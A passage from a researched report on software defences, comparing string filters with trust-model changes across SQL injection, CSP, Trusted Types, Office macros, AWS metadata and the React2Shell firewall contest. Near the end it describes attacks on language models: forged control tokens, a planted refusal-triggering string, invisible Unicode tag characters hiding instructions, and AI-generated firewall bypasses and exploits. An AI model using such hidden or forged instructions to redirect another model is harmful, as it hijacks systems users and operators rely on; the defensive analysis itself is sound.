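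All 14 vulnerabilities affected applications that relied on the default blocklist. Applications running the same version of XStream were safe if their developers had already followed the advice to set up a minimal allowlist. This comparison is better evidence for allowlists than a fall in the yearly count, because the attacks were also the same and only the list differed.

The indexes give different totals for XStream. *xstream* lists 39 entries, 25 of which it marks as allowing remote code execution, and *x-stream xstream Vulnerabilities* lists 35 since 2016. On either count, the August 2021 release accounts for more than a third of the entries. The next release, in January 2022, dealt with a single vulnerability, which let an attacker overload a program with deeply nested data. A later entry in stack.watch's list also concerns a crash. An allowlist of classes does not limit how much work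 the permitted classes can cause, so problems of this kind were likely to remain.

### How common incomplete repairs are

Zero-days are vulnerabilities that attackers exploit before the maker has a patch. In a review of 2020 for Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for vulnerabilities in widely used software, Maddie Stone found that six of the 24 zero-days detected that year were closely related to vulnerabilities that were already public. For the first half of 2022, she found that at least nine of 18 were variants of vulnerabilities that makers had already patched. Her review of the whole of 2022 found that 17 of 41 were variants of previously reported vulnerabilities.

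Stone uses "variant" for related vulnerabilities as well as rewritten payloads. In some of her cases, a patch stopped one exploit without removing the cause, as Bash's first patch did. Her figures include only detected attacks, and with so few cases a year, the percentage can change a good deal by chance.

In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (2017), Frank Li and Vern Paxson started from patches instead of attacks. They examined more than 4,000 fixes for over 3,000 vulnerabilities in 682 open-source projects and found that 7% of the fixes were incomplete. This is consistent with Stone's much higher percentages, because most vulnerabilities never become zero-days and attackers have good reason to look near a recent patch, where they can see that the software was weak.

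Both studies include ordinary coding errors, such as memory-handling mistakes, and neither reports design-level vulnerabilities separately. They show that incomplete repairs are a general problem in software, but not whether design-level vulnerabilities are harder to repair than others.

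## Changing what the system trusts

Developers have changed the trust model of databases, browsers, Windows, Office and Amazon's cloud, as they did with Bash and Log4j. Some of these changes cut attacks sharply, but most took years and broke software that people relied on.

### Separating commands from data in SQL

Suppose an online shop lets customers look up their orders by surname. The application builds a database command by joining a fixed beginning, the text the customer typed, and a closing quotation mark. For a customer called Smith, the database receives:

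`SELECT item FROM orders WHERE surname = 'Smith'`

If a customer is called O'Brien, the apostrophe ends the quoted text early, so the database parses "Brien" as part of the command and reports an error. An attacker can type an apostrophe on purpose and follow it with text that forms a different valid command, such as one that returns every customer's orders. In effect, the shop trusts anyone who fills in the form to write part of the command.

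A filter that blocks SQL's command words rejects legitimate input, because many of those words are ordinary English. A shop that blocks "union" cannot accept an address on Union Street. The filter would also miss many attacks, because SQL ignores capitalization, accepts a comment in place of a space and offers several ways to write the same condition.

Escaping works better. In SQL, two apostrophes inside quoted text stand for one, so the application can double the apostrophe and O'Brien will get the right orders. But this protects only text inside quotation marks. If customers look up an order by its number, the command has no quotation marks around the input:

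`SELECT item FROM orders WHERE number = 7`

The input "7 OR 1=1" contains no characters that need escaping, but it makes the condition true for every order in the table because 1 always equals 1.

Escaping also may not protect a value that is stored and used again. The application doubles the apostrophe when it saves a name, but the database stores the name with a single apostrophe. Months later, another program reads the name, treats it as safe because it came from the company's own database, and adds it to a new command without escaping it. Specialists call this second-order injection.

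A parameterized query avoids these problems by sending the command and the data separately. The application first sends the command with a placeholder:

`SELECT item FROM orders WHERE surname = ?`

The database parses this text, checks that the table and columns exist, and fixes the command's structure. The application then sends the surname, which the database compares with the entries in the column. Because parsing is already over, the database treats an apostrophe or a command word as part of the name. If someone types an attack, the database searches for orders from a customer with that text as a surname, and normally finds none.

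Let P(x) be the structure that the parser finds in a text x. When the application joins a customer's text s between two fixed pieces a and b, the structure is P(a + s + b), which depends on s. With a parameterized query q, the structure is P(q) whatever the customer types, so nobody has to list the dangerous values of s.

This reasoning assumes that the two parts are sent separately. Some programming libraries imitate parameters by escaping the value and joining the text themselves, so their safety once again depends on the escaping. Parameters, like Dejector, also cannot stop a customer from typing somebody else's order number.

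### Why SQL injection still happens

Java has offered parameterized queries since 1997, and hackers had publicly described SQL injection by 1998. Yet in 2023 a criminal group used an SQL injection in MOVEit, a file-transfer product, to steal data from more than 2,000 organisations.

One reason is old code. Databases still accept commands that an application has assembled from pieces of text, because the finished text looks like any other command. Programmers therefore have to find and rewrite each unsafe query. A large product may contain thousands, and an attacker needs only one that they missed.

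The other reason is that some parts of a command cannot be parameters. The database needs table names, column names and the sort direction before it can settle the command's structure. A shop that lets customers sort by price or date therefore has to change the column name in the command to match the customer's choice. The safe method is to keep a small allowlist in the application. The customer's choice selects one of the column names the programmer wrote, so the customer's own text never enters the command. Some programmers instead paste in whatever the browser sent, which is less work.

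### Making browser functions refuse plain text

Web pages have a similar problem with strings. A page might take a search term from its own address and display it with a function that interprets text as HTML, the language of web pages. If the term contains code, the browser may run it. This is called DOM-based cross-site scripting, after the Document Object Model, the browser's internal model of the page. In *Trusted Types*, a progress report from Google, Kotowicz (2021) counts around 60 browser functions that can cause it. He says it consistently made up more than half of the cross-site scripting that outsiders reported to the company.

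Those functions normally accept any string. Trusted Types is a browser feature that lets a website make them reject plain strings and accept only what the W3C draft standard *Trusted Types* (2024) calls "non-spoofable, typed values". The website's developers write functions called policies, which make a string safe (for example by removing any scripts) and return it as a typed value. Only a policy can create these values. web.dev's *Prevent DOM-based cross-site scripting vulnerabilities with Trusted Types* explains that mistakes in the policies are then the only way to introduce this vulnerability, so a reviewer can read a few policies instead of the whole application.

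Google had switched on Trusted Types in 130 services by mid-2021. The browser then rejected some harmless code as well as dangerous code. For instance, some programs cleared part of a page by assigning it an empty string, and programmers had to rewrite them. Kotowicz lists 88 incompatibilities, with 53 in Google's shared libraries, 20 in individual applications and 15 in third-party code. Having so many in shared libraries helped, because one repair to a library fixed the problem for every application that used it. After some pilot projects, the team could convert more than 100 services in parallel.

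Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code, has nearly a million lines, and 108 places in it were incompatible with Trusted Types. Its developers could fix three quarters of them easily, without writing a policy. But Kotowicz says that Trusted Types would break all of AngularJS, Google's old web toolkit, and that its users should move to something else.

By mid-2021, Google had seen no DOM-based cross-site scripting in the converted applications. The Register later quoted a Google representative as saying that cross-site scripting of all kinds accounted for 30% of the company's bug bounty rewards in 2018 and 4.1% in 2023, and that all of the 2023 rewards were for sites without Trusted Types. In three years, Google had not learned of any cases on sites that used the feature, whether from outside reports, real attacks or its own research.

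The fall from 30% to 4.1% is an 86% fall in the vulnerability class's share of the money Google paid for vulnerabilities, and that share would also shrink if Google paid more for other kinds. Report URI, which sells monitoring for browser security policies, presents it in *Google chose CSP* as an 86% fall in the class itself. The absence of cases on converted sites is stronger evidence, but it can't be credited to Trusted Types alone. *A Recipe for Scaling Security* (Dworken, 2024) reports no cross-site scripting in hundreds of Google applications that combined Trusted Types with other protections, including safer templates for building pages.

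Kotowicz also reviewed earlier reports of DOM-based cross-site scripting at Google and estimated that Trusted Types would have prevented at least 61% of them. Most of the others came from faults in the code that removes scripts, or from AngularJS. The rest came from "legacy conversions", which are old code that Google allows to create typed values that might be unsafe. Google keeps a list of these conversions and tracks their removal.

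Developers outside Google may have more trouble. The browser accepts a policy that returns every string unchanged, even though such a policy protects nobody. *Trust Me If You Can* describes a study that gave 13 professional web developers a coding task to find out what obstacles they face. The paper notes that, in theory, the developer's only remaining job is to write a proper sanitizer, the code that makes strings safe. Many of the faults Google analyzed were also in sanitizers.

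All major browsers have supported Trusted Types since February 2026, nearly six years after Chrome first did, according to Website Spec, a reference site for web developers. It is hard to tell how many developers have adopted the feature. HTTP Archive's *Security*, a survey of the web in 2025, found the same Trusted Types setting in about 12% of the security policies on mobile pages. The setting sends its reports to an address connected with Android, and the survey found no explanation for why it was so common.

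### AutoRun

Sometimes the maker can keep a feature but switch it off for material from outside. For years, when someone plugged in a USB drive, Windows looked for a file called Autorun.inf and used it to start or offer a program on the drive. This made installing software convenient, but it also helped malicious programs such as the Conficker worm spread between computers by copying themselves to USB drives.

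Microsoft announced in April 2009 that Windows 7 would no longer do this for USB drives, and in November it offered the same change to users of older versions as an optional download. In February 2011 it began sending the change to Windows XP and Vista computers automatically. CDs and DVDs kept the old behaviour.

Microsoft did not call this a security update. Shostack (2011), in *Deeper insight into the Security Advisory 967940 update*, explained that Microsoft used "vulnerability" to mean accidental functionality that lets someone violate a system's security, and AutoRun was there by design. AutoRun would be a vulnerability under Shirey's broader definition. Shostack added that a security update should fix a problem and all its known variants, and this one deliberately did not change how discs were handled. He thought discs were less dangerous because people burn CDs less often than they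 plug in USB drives.

Microsoft's *Autorun-Related Malware Declines and the June 2011 Security Bulletin Release* (2011) reports that by May 2011, infections per scanned computer with malware that could spread through AutoRun had fallen by 59% on Windows XP and 74% on Vista, compared with 2010. The Register's *Malware abusing Windows Autorun plummets* (2011) reports 1.3 million fewer infections in the three months after the update than in the three months before.

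The comparison with 2010 is open to some doubt, because infections had peaked in June of that year and might already have been falling. Computerworld's *Windows XP, Vista AutoRun update reduces malware infections by 82%* gives a better comparison for the latest version of XP, where infections fell by 62% from January 2011, the month before the update. Still, nobody can say how many infections AutoRun itself had caused, because most of this malware had several ways to spread, and Shostack admitted that Microsoft could not tell which one had worked on a given computer.

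The change stopped USB drives from offering to install their own software. Some manufacturers adapted by using U3, which makes part of a USB drive appear to Windows as a CD. An attacker who built special hardware could do the same, but a worm that copies itself to ordinary drives could not, and worms were the main problem.

Panda Security notes that Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010, spread from USB drives even to computers with AutoRun disabled, through a fault in how Windows handled shortcut files. Microsoft repaired that fault separately.

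### Office macros from the internet

A macro is a small program inside a document, used for tasks such as updating a spreadsheet automatically. Criminals sent macros by e-mail for decades. Office displayed a warning before running them, but the warning had an "Enable Content" button, and the criminals wrote messages that persuaded people to click it.

In 2022, Microsoft removed the button for enabling macros in Office files from the internet. Windows attaches a label called the Mark of the Web to files that arrive through a browser or as e-mail attachments. Under the new rule, described in Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*, Office blocks macros in a marked file unless it has another reason to trust them, such as a signature from an approved publisher. Users can still remove the mark, but they have to open the file's properties and tick a box. The decision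 does not depend on what the macro's code does, so rewriting the code does not help an attacker.

Early in July 2022, Microsoft withdrew the block after complaints from some clients, according to The Record's *Hacker use of Microsoft macros plummeted after default block*. In a statement quoted in ThreatDown's *Microsoft appears to be rolling back Office Macro blocking* (2022), the company said the withdrawal was temporary and would give it time to make the change easier to use. Microsoft restored the block by the end of the month. Companies that exchanged macros legitimately had to sign them, move them to trusted locations or unblock them one by one.

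The security company Proofpoint found that e-mail campaigns with macro attachments fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Most users did not yet have Microsoft's block, which reached Office's main update channel only on 27 July. But Microsoft had announced it in February, and a similar restriction on an older kind of Excel macro in October 2021, so much of the fall seems to come from attackers preparing for the change. Cybersecurity Dive reports that macros barely appeared in research data by 2023, compared with almost 700 campaigns using the main type in 2021.

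The attackers switched to other files. Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022) counted nearly 175% more campaigns with shortcut files or with container files, which hold other files. Containers helped the attackers because Windows put the Mark of the Web on the container but not on the document the user took out of it, so Office treated that document as local. Microsoft later closed this gap in Windows.

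Container files then became rare in attacks too. Dark Reading's *How Cybercriminals Adapted to Microsoft Blocking Macros by Default* (2023) attributes this to Microsoft's fix, while IBM thinks one common type probably declined because e-mail filters got better at detecting it. Attackers moved on to web pages with files hidden inside, PDFs and documents for OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program. IBM saw very few OneNote attacks after March 2023 and thinks this was probably because Microsoft began blocking dangerous files in OneNote documents that April.

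The block therefore nearly ended one method of attack. These figures count campaigns, so they do not show whether fewer people were infected, and a few large criminal groups can change the count considerably. The attackers did lose a dependable method, however. Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* found that no single technique had replaced macros and that criminals were changing methods quickly, which takes time and effort.

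### Asking for proof from the caller

Amazon rents out virtual machines. A program on one of them can fetch information about the machine, including temporary credentials for the customer's other Amazon services, from a fixed internal address. Only the machine can reach this address, and for years the metadata service behind it answered any simple request without requiring further proof that the program should have access.

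However, many web applications fetch addresses that strangers submit, for instance to show link previews. An attacker could submit the internal address and have the application fetch the credentials. This attack, called server-side request forgery, makes the application a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. A blocklist for the internal address is unreliable because the same address can be written in several ways, and a harmless-looking web address can redirect to it.

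In 2019, an attacker stole data on about 106 million people from the bank Capital One. The deputy was the web application firewall that was supposed to protect the bank's servers. It was misconfigured and passed on requests from outside, which let the attacker get credentials from the metadata service.

That November, Amazon introduced a second version of the service. A program must now get a token by sending a PUT request with a special header, then include the token in every later request. An application that fetches links normally sends a GET request and lets the stranger choose only the address, so it cannot get a token by accident. The service also rejects token requests that carry a header proxies commonly add when they forward traffic. By default, Amazon limits the reply containing the token to a single step across the network, so it cannot travel beyond the machine.

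That last limit broke some legitimate programs. Programs in containers (isolated compartments within a machine) can be one network step further away, and the token did not reach those that were until an administrator raised the limit. Customers also had to update software written for the first version. The new version does not help if an attacker can choose the request's type and headers, or can already run programs on the machine.

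The new version also does not help while the old one is still switched on, because an attacker can use the old one. Amazon left both available so that existing software would keep working. Newly released types of machine began to require the new version by default only in 2024, and customers can still turn the old one back on. It is hard to measure how many attacks the change has stopped, since a refused request from an attacker looks much like one from outdated software.

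### When an allowlist is too broad

Allowlists worked better than blocklists for Java objects, and programmers often treat them as the safe choice in general. Content Security Policy (CSP) is a good test of that rule. A website can use CSP to tell the browser which scripts it may run on a page, so that a script inserted by an attacker will not run. Most early policies were allowlists of hosts, the servers that scripts could come from.

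In *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (2016), Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues extracted 26,011 distinct policies from Google's search index and found that an attacker could get around 94.72% of them. This often-quoted figure is not a fair measure of allowlists, because most of the policies included "unsafe-inline", a setting that permits scripts written directly into the page and so removes the protection whatever the list contains. Some of the policies were not meant to stop scripts at all.

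The researchers also examined 2,437 strict policies without such obvious gaps. They could still bypass 51.05% of these, and in 41.65% the allowlist included at least one unsafe host. The true figures are probably higher, because their automated search looked for only a few kinds of weakness.

Most of the unsafe hosts were reputable. Many offered JSONP, an old way to share data between websites, in which the server sends a script that begins with a function name the requester chooses. An attacker could request such a script with malicious code in place of the name, and the browser would run it because it came from an approved host. Other hosts stored copies of AngularJS, which evaluates expressions it finds in a page. If the attacker inserted an expression into the page and loaded AngularJS from the approved host, the library would evaluate that expression. Like the gadgets in Java, JSONP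 and AngularJS worked as their developers intended, and neither was dangerous until a policy approved the host.

Fourteen of the 15 hosts that appeared most often in the allowlists had a weakness of this kind. Longer lists were less secure. The median policy approved 12 hosts, and the researchers bypassed 94.8% of the policies of that length. Removing JSONP and AngularJS from the ten worst hosts would have made little difference, because other hosts on the lists would still have exposed 66% of all policies.

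These allowlists failed because their entries were too broad. A website's owner cannot check every script that a large host serves now or will serve later. Approving a class in Jackson means trusting much less code. The host's name can also be unreliable. In *Complex Security Policy*, Roth, Barron and colleagues studied the policies of 10,000 popular domains over time and found seemingly secure allowlists that contained expired or misspelt domain names, which an attacker could register.

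CSP can also allow individual scripts by hash, a short code calculated from a script's exact contents. The browser then refuses a script if even one character has changed. This is much safer than approving a host, but the owner has to update the list of hashes whenever a script changes.

Weichselbaum and colleagues recommended nonces instead. A nonce is an unguessable value that the server creates each time it sends a page and attaches to its own scripts. The browser runs only scripts with the right nonce, which an attacker cannot know, regardless of where the scripts come from. They also proposed a setting called "strict-dynamic", which lets an approved script load others so that site owners do not have to label every script by hand.

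Dworken says that CSP now blocks a large fraction of the cross-site scripting that outsiders report to Google. Nonces may not stop DOM-based cross-site scripting, in which an approved script that already has its nonce handles an attacker's text unsafely. Google uses Trusted Types for these cases.

Most websites have not followed this advice. HTTP Archive found CSP on 21.9% of websites in 2025. Among the policies that restrict scripts, 92% contained "unsafe-inline", about 20% used nonces and about 10% used "strict-dynamic". Owners often keep "unsafe-inline" for very old browsers, and newer browsers ignore it when the policy also has a nonce. Roughly 70% of the policies have "unsafe-inline" without a nonce, so they probably still allow any script written into the page. Fewer than 1% of policies in the 2016 sample used nonces, so there has been progress, though the two surveys counted policies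 differently.

### What the changes have in common, and what they cost

The successful changes all rely on something that outsiders cannot easily supply through the text or file they control. A customer's surname cannot become part of the command in a parameterized query, and an attacker who inserts a script cannot guess the nonce it needs. By contrast, attackers could bypass host allowlists by getting an approved host to deliver a script of their choice, and they could bypass the Mark of the Web as long as a container could remove the mark.

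Defaults mattered nearly as much as the mechanism. Microsoft's AutoRun change was available as a download for 15 months before the company sent it out automatically, and Panda Security considered the download effectively useless for protecting XP users. Sophos' *Office macro security on again off again feature now back on again* says that Microsoft had already offered a setting to block macros from the internet, but it was off by default and not easy for small businesses and home users to turn on. The makers moved slowly:

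| Change | Available as an option | On by default | How to restore the old behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRun off for USB drives (XP and Vista) | November 2009 | February 2011 | Run a Microsoft repair tool |
| Internet macros blocked in Office | Before 2022 | July 2022 to January 2023, depending on the update channel | Unblock the file or trust its source |
| Second version of Amazon's metadata service | November 2019 | 2024, for new types of machine | Change a setting |
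| Trusted Types | 2020, in Chrome | Never; each website has to switch it on | Remove the setting |

When The Register asked why the AutoRun change had taken so long, a Microsoft manager said that the company had needed to move its partners to newer technology first. Every maker also compromised by leaving a way to restore the old behaviour, as the last column of the table shows. That option made the change acceptable to customers who depended on the old behaviour, but an attacker can exploit it by persuading someone to use it.

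According to figures Google has published, its security team filed almost 800 requests with the teams responsible for individual services to spread CSP through the company. Dworken roughly estimates that those teams spent four engineering years or more on the requests, assuming at least five days for each service that made the change and half a day for each that declined. At five days each, making the change in all 800 would have taken about 16 working years, so the lower figure implies that most declined. The estimate leaves out the security team's own time, which Dworken calls massive.

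Google's security team therefore began making such changes itself. It first collects data from live services to find out what would break, then edits the code centrally and rolls out the change gradually so it can reverse any step that causes trouble. Dworken estimates that six changes made this way in 2023 would have taken at least 20 engineering years by the old method. Few companies have the tools to copy this, but smaller ones can use CSP's report-only mode, in which the browser records what a policy would have blocked but doesn't block it. Google still uses that mode for the strict policy on its own search homepage, according to Report URI, although Gmail, YouTube and several other Google services enforce theirs.

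## What string filters fix, and what they cost

A company can deploy a new filter rule within an hour, while changing what a system trusts can take years. In a few narrow cases, the filter fixes the problem completely and permanently. More often it only delays attackers, and some filters have blocked innocent users or created new vulnerabilities.

### When a filter can be complete

A filter can catch every attack without blocking legitimate input if four conditions hold:

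1. Every attack needs at least one symbol from a closed list, which outsiders cannot extend.
2. The input is in canonical form when the filter checks it.
3. The filter and the interpreter use the same grammar.
4. Legitimate input never has those symbols in that position.

Log4j's lookups met the first condition but not always the second, because an application could decode text after the firewall had checked it.

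The control tokens of a language model can meet all four. A model receives text as tokens, which are numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. Chat systems reserve a few of these numbers as control tokens, which mark things such as where the user's turn or the operator's instructions begin. Each control token also has a written form so that programmers can refer to it. If the program that converts text to tokens turns this written form into the real control token wherever it appears, a visitor can type it and forge a message from the operator.

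The model's maker fixes the list of control tokens, and customers have no reason to send one. The program that converts text to tokens can therefore refuse any customer text that contains the written form of a control token, as OpenAI's tiktoken library does by default. It can also encode the written form as ordinary characters, so that people can discuss control tokens without producing one. No parser differential arises, because the same program checks the text and produces the tokens. But this stops only forged control tokens. A visitor can still claim in plain words that the operator wants something, and the model may comply.

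A defender also needs to know every string to filter. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, describes a test string that Anthropic published for developers to check how their programs handled a refusal. Outsiders could plant it in a document, and Claude would stop when it reached the string. An application could safely have removed the string, since no customer needed it. However, Frichette's page links to a second such string, which a filter for the first would have missed. By May 2026, Anthropic had changed the system so that the string no longer had this effect, which protected every application at once.

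Unicode's tag characters are invisible copies of the ordinary letters, digits and punctuation marks. Many language models can read them, so an attacker can use them to hide an instruction in an e-mail. All 97 are in one numbered range, so a filter can find every one after it has decoded the text. They have a legitimate use in the flag emoji for England, Scotland and Wales, which are each a black flag followed by tag characters, so a careful filter makes an exception for those three exact sequences. The filter has to delete the other tag characters before it runs any other check, because deletion can create forbidden words. Other invisible characters are harder to ban, such as the one Persian uses to keep neighbouring letters from joining.

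Escaping text for a web page works for similar reasons. Between tags, only two characters have a special meaning to the browser: "<", which starts a tag, and "&", which starts a code for another character. If the application replaces both with their codes, no comment can add markup to the page. But an attack in a link's address may need only letters and a colon, which this escaping leaves unchanged.

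Many form fields take less regular input. *WAPP* (2026) describes a system that learns an allowlist for each field of a website from live traffic. On fields with a narrow format, it blocked attacks that had got past a standard set of attack patterns. On free text, it blocked legitimate messages, and one free-text rule admitted attacks even though its training traffic was clean. Attackers can also corrupt the rules by adding malicious requests to the training traffic. Two such requests among roughly a thousand were enough to weaken the rule for a username field, and five broke it. On another test set, screening the training requests raised the measured resistance to this poisoning from 53% to 90%.

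### Buying time against React2Shell

In December 2025, attackers exploiting a vulnerability called React2Shell put several companies' filters under heavy attack. React is a widely used library for building web pages. Next.js is a toolkit based on React, and its maintainer, Vercel, also hosts websites. A part of React that runs on the server did not properly check which properties of an object a visitor's request could name, so an attacker could use a single request to reach the function that turns text into running code. This was an ordinary coding error, and the patch added the missing check.

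Vercel had warned other large hosting and firewall companies before the public announcement on 3 December, so they had rules ready. About 30 hours later, the first working exploit by an outsider appeared, according to sylvie, who found the vulnerability with Lachlan Davidson. Amazon's published firewall rules may have helped, because a rule that matches an exploit also reveals part of it. People who worked alongside the exploit's author told sylvie that the rules had given them a big clue.

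Vercel then offered $50,000 for every distinct technique that got an attack past its firewall. Vercel's *Our $1 million hacker challenge for React2Shell* reports that 116 researchers sent in 156 reports. The company validated 38 of them, covering 20 techniques, and issued 20 rule updates in the first 48 hours. Its average response time fell from two hours to thirty minutes. In the weeks after the announcement, the firewall blocked over 6 million attempts. sylvie counted 23 paid bypasses, slightly more than the 20 techniques Vercel reported.

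Participants worked out from the outside how the rules changed. At first, the firewall divided a submitted form into fields and searched each one for a property name that the exploit needed. Researchers found several ways to make the firewall and the application read the form differently. Vercel eventually stopped parsing the form and searched the whole raw request instead. Hacktron, a security company whose team won $170,000, says this eliminated the parsing differences but made the firewall somewhat slower and could cause false positives (harmless requests that a filter blocks).

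Other bypasses used React's own data format. In one, the attacker made the application decode the same text repeatedly, so they could always add one more layer of encoding than the firewall removed. Vercel says its firewall now keeps decoding until the text is fully normalized. *Playing Cat and Mouse with WAF*, by two other prize-winners, maple3142 and Ginoah, describes a different final rule, in which the firewall decodes the text four times, then rejects it if it still contains an encoding mark.

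Either rule stops the trick, however many layers the attacker adds. But the mark is a backslash followed by a "u", so the four-round version would also reject a form containing a Windows path such as C:\Users, unless Vercel applies it only to certain requests.

### How well the firewall held

The 6 million blocked attempts do not show how many attacks got through. Vercel could estimate that because it had put a second layer of defence inside the application. JavaScript programs can turn text into code through a property that every function has, and the second layer blocks this while React is processing a request. It works without recognising the attack, so disguising the request makes no difference. Vercel expected legitimate applications never to turn text into code this way during that processing, and a trial found none that did.

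The second layer covers 96% of Vercel's traffic and alerts the security team whenever it stops something. Each alert means an attack got past the firewall. From these records, Vercel concluded "with high confidence" that the firewall had been highly effective.

A record of what the filter missed is much better evidence than a count of what it blocked. But Vercel sells the firewall, and it published neither the number of alerts nor the date when the second layer went live. On 4 December, sylvie got past the firewall on a site hosted by Vercel, and the exploit then worked, despite the company's assurances that its platform had further protection. Vercel's conclusion may well be right for the later weeks, but it probably does not apply to the first days.

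Large block counts can also come from a small number of senders. Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* reports 582 million rule matches between 3 and 11 December, or 3.49 million an hour. These came from an average of about 3,600 internet addresses, so each address accounted for nearly a thousand matches an hour. Some of the most common senders identified themselves as security scanning tools, which companies also use to check their own sites.

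Vercel still described upgrading as "the only true fix". The faulty code stayed in place behind the filter, and the rules covered only reported techniques. Within days, researchers found two more vulnerabilities in the same part of React, and these needed their own patches and rules. CyberScoop's *Inside Vercel's sleep-deprived race to contain React2Shell* reports that by mid-December, the security company Palo Alto Networks had confirmed more than 60 affected organisations, and that nearly 200 working exploits were public.

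### Blocking innocent requests

Even a low error rate can block many innocent people, because attacks are usually a tiny share of traffic. Suppose a website receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are attacks. Its filter catches every attack and wrongly blocks 0.1% of innocent requests:

(10,000,000 − 100) × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

The filter blocks about 10,100 requests, and only 1% of them are attacks. For attacks to make up even half of the blocked requests, the error rate would have to fall to 0.001%, or one innocent request in 100,000.

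But if a wave of attacks makes one million of the 10 million requests hostile, the same filter blocks all of them and 9,000 innocent requests, so more than 99% of what it blocks is hostile. This is a good argument for using strict rules in an emergency and reviewing them when the wave is over.

Small tests cannot detect error rates this low. The *WAPP* experiments checked rules against sets of 15 to 180 legitimate values, in which an error rate of 0.1% would probably not produce any mistakes. *WAPP* accepts a false-positive rate of up to 5%, which would block half a million legitimate requests on the imaginary website. Vercel and Cloudflare gave no false-positive rate with their React2Shell figures.

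The errors also affect some people more than others. Members of a programming forum are more likely than a florist's customers to post text that looks like an attack, and a person whose surname triggers a rule will have the same problem on every visit.

### Browser filters that created holes

Microsoft and Google once built filters for cross-site scripting into their browsers. Microsoft introduced its XSS Filter with Internet Explorer 8 in 2008, and Google added XSS Auditor to Chrome in 2010. Both targeted attacks in which a link contains code and the website copies that code into the page it returns, as a search page might when it repeats the search term. The browser compared its request with the returned page and treated any script that appeared in both as an attack.

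However, the script might have been part of the page all along, and the browser could not tell. The Chromium Projects' *XSS Auditor* explains how attackers exploited this. An attacker could copy one of a page's own scripts, perhaps one the page needed for its security, into a link to that page. Chrome would then disable the script for anyone who followed the link.

From version 57, Chrome blocked the whole page instead. This made another attack more useful. A hostile website could load someone else's page inside its own and guess at text in it. If Chrome blocked the page, the guess was right, so the attacker could learn content that browsers normally keep from other websites. Google fixed most of the known ways to detect the blocking, but not all.

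Microsoft's filter rewrote suspicious text so that it would not run. David Lindsay and Eduardo Vela Nava found that one of these changes could make an attacker's text run on a previously safe page. Microsoft's *Creating XSS* confirms this and explains that changing a character such as a quotation mark can alter how the browser reads the rest of the page.

Microsoft removed its filter from the Edge browser in October 2018. Lawrence (2018) explains why in *An Update on the Edge XSS Filter*. The filter could address only one of four classes of cross-site scripting, and in the worst cases its regular expressions took several seconds of processor time. Researchers kept finding bypasses, which stayed useful for a long time because Internet Explorer's updates were months apart. A mistake in the April 2018 update then made the filter check the wrong page loads. While dealing with the resulting complaints,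 Microsoft's developers decided that the filter's drawbacks had long outweighed its benefits.

Google disabled XSS Auditor in August 2019. According to Sophos, Vela Nava, by then a security engineer at Google, said the company had surveyed every internal cross-site scripting bug that triggered the filter over three months and found a way around it for each one. He also said it was hard to persuade developers to fix a bug when the browser reported that it had stopped the attack. Sepez (2019) adds in *Intent to Deprecate and Remove* that the filter broke some legitimate websites and that, once it had detected something, "there's nothing good to do".

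WebKit, the browser engine behind Safari, kept its version until 2021. Fulgham (2021), in *Intent to Remove*, called the remaining benefit small, "perhaps nonexistent".

These filters failed the fourth condition because the text they looked for could also be a normal part of the page. Microsoft recommended that websites use Content Security Policy instead.

### An outage during a firewall change

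To save memory, Cloudflare's firewall inspected only the first 128 kilobytes of a request's body. Next.js accepted bodies of up to a megabyte by default, so an attacker could put the harmful part after the first 128 kilobytes. Davidson and sylvie got past the firewall this way on the day React2Shell became public, and reported the bypass to Cloudflare.

Two days later, Cloudflare was raising the limit to one megabyte. According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers were introducing the new limit gradually when they noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules could not handle it. They switched the tool off through a separate system that sends changes to every server within seconds. On servers running an older version of Cloudflare's software, the change triggered a programming error that nobody had noticed for years, and those servers answered almost every request with an error message.

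The outage on 5 December lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handles. All of them used the company's standard set of firewall rules. No attacker was involved. A similar failure on 18 November lasted about two hours and ten minutes and also began with a change meant to improve customers' security.

Emergency rules are useful because they reach every server quickly, but mistakes in them can spread just as fast. Cloudflare has since begun work on releasing such changes in stages, with automatic checks and a quick way to undo them. This will make its network safer but may delay some urgent rules.

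Cloudflare also plans to let traffic through, instead of rejecting it, when one of its own configuration files is faulty. That is reasonable if outsiders cannot cause the fault. In the Vercel challenge, Hacktron found that an outsider could make Vercel's firewall fail by putting certain unusual bytes in a header. The firewall then passed the request on without checking it.

### Whether AI shortens the delay

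A filter stops an attack only until someone finds a variant that gets past it, and AI systems can now do part of that search. As recently as October 2025, they were bad at it. *PACEbench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gave seven models up to five attempts at each of three websites behind open-source firewalls, and none got through. But the models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini, which are well out of date.

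*Adversarial SQL Injection Generation with LLM-Based Architectures* (Karakoc and Yilmaz, 2026) tested AI-written SQL injections against ten firewalls. The main system got at most 5.7% of its payloads past the open-source firewalls with written rules, but 49.5% past Cloudflare's and up to 92% past firewalls that relied on machine learning. Not all of these would have worked as attacks, since only 60% to 64% of the system's payloads ran successfully on a test database. Even so, at a rate of 5.7%, 57 of every thousand payloads would get past the firewall. The study also used old models, such as GPT-4o.

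A model is much better at finding bypasses when it can see the filter's code and test its attempts. After Vercel's challenge, Hacktron asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to find bypasses. Given only an example attack, the model mostly wasted its effort. When the team gave it source code for the firewall and a way to test its attempts, it found every bypass the team had found by hand. The team had reconstructed that code from its own bypasses, so the code was certain to contain those holes. Still, an attacker facing an open-source firewall also has the source code, and can test attempts on a private copy without alerting anyone.

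Newer models are also much better at writing exploits in general. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan built agents on Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 that wrote over 40 distinct exploits for a single vulnerability. In *ExploitGym* (2026), the best agent used Claude Mythos Preview and produced working exploits for 157 test cases, with a two-hour limit on each. Turning on standard defences cut success rates substantially, but not to zero.

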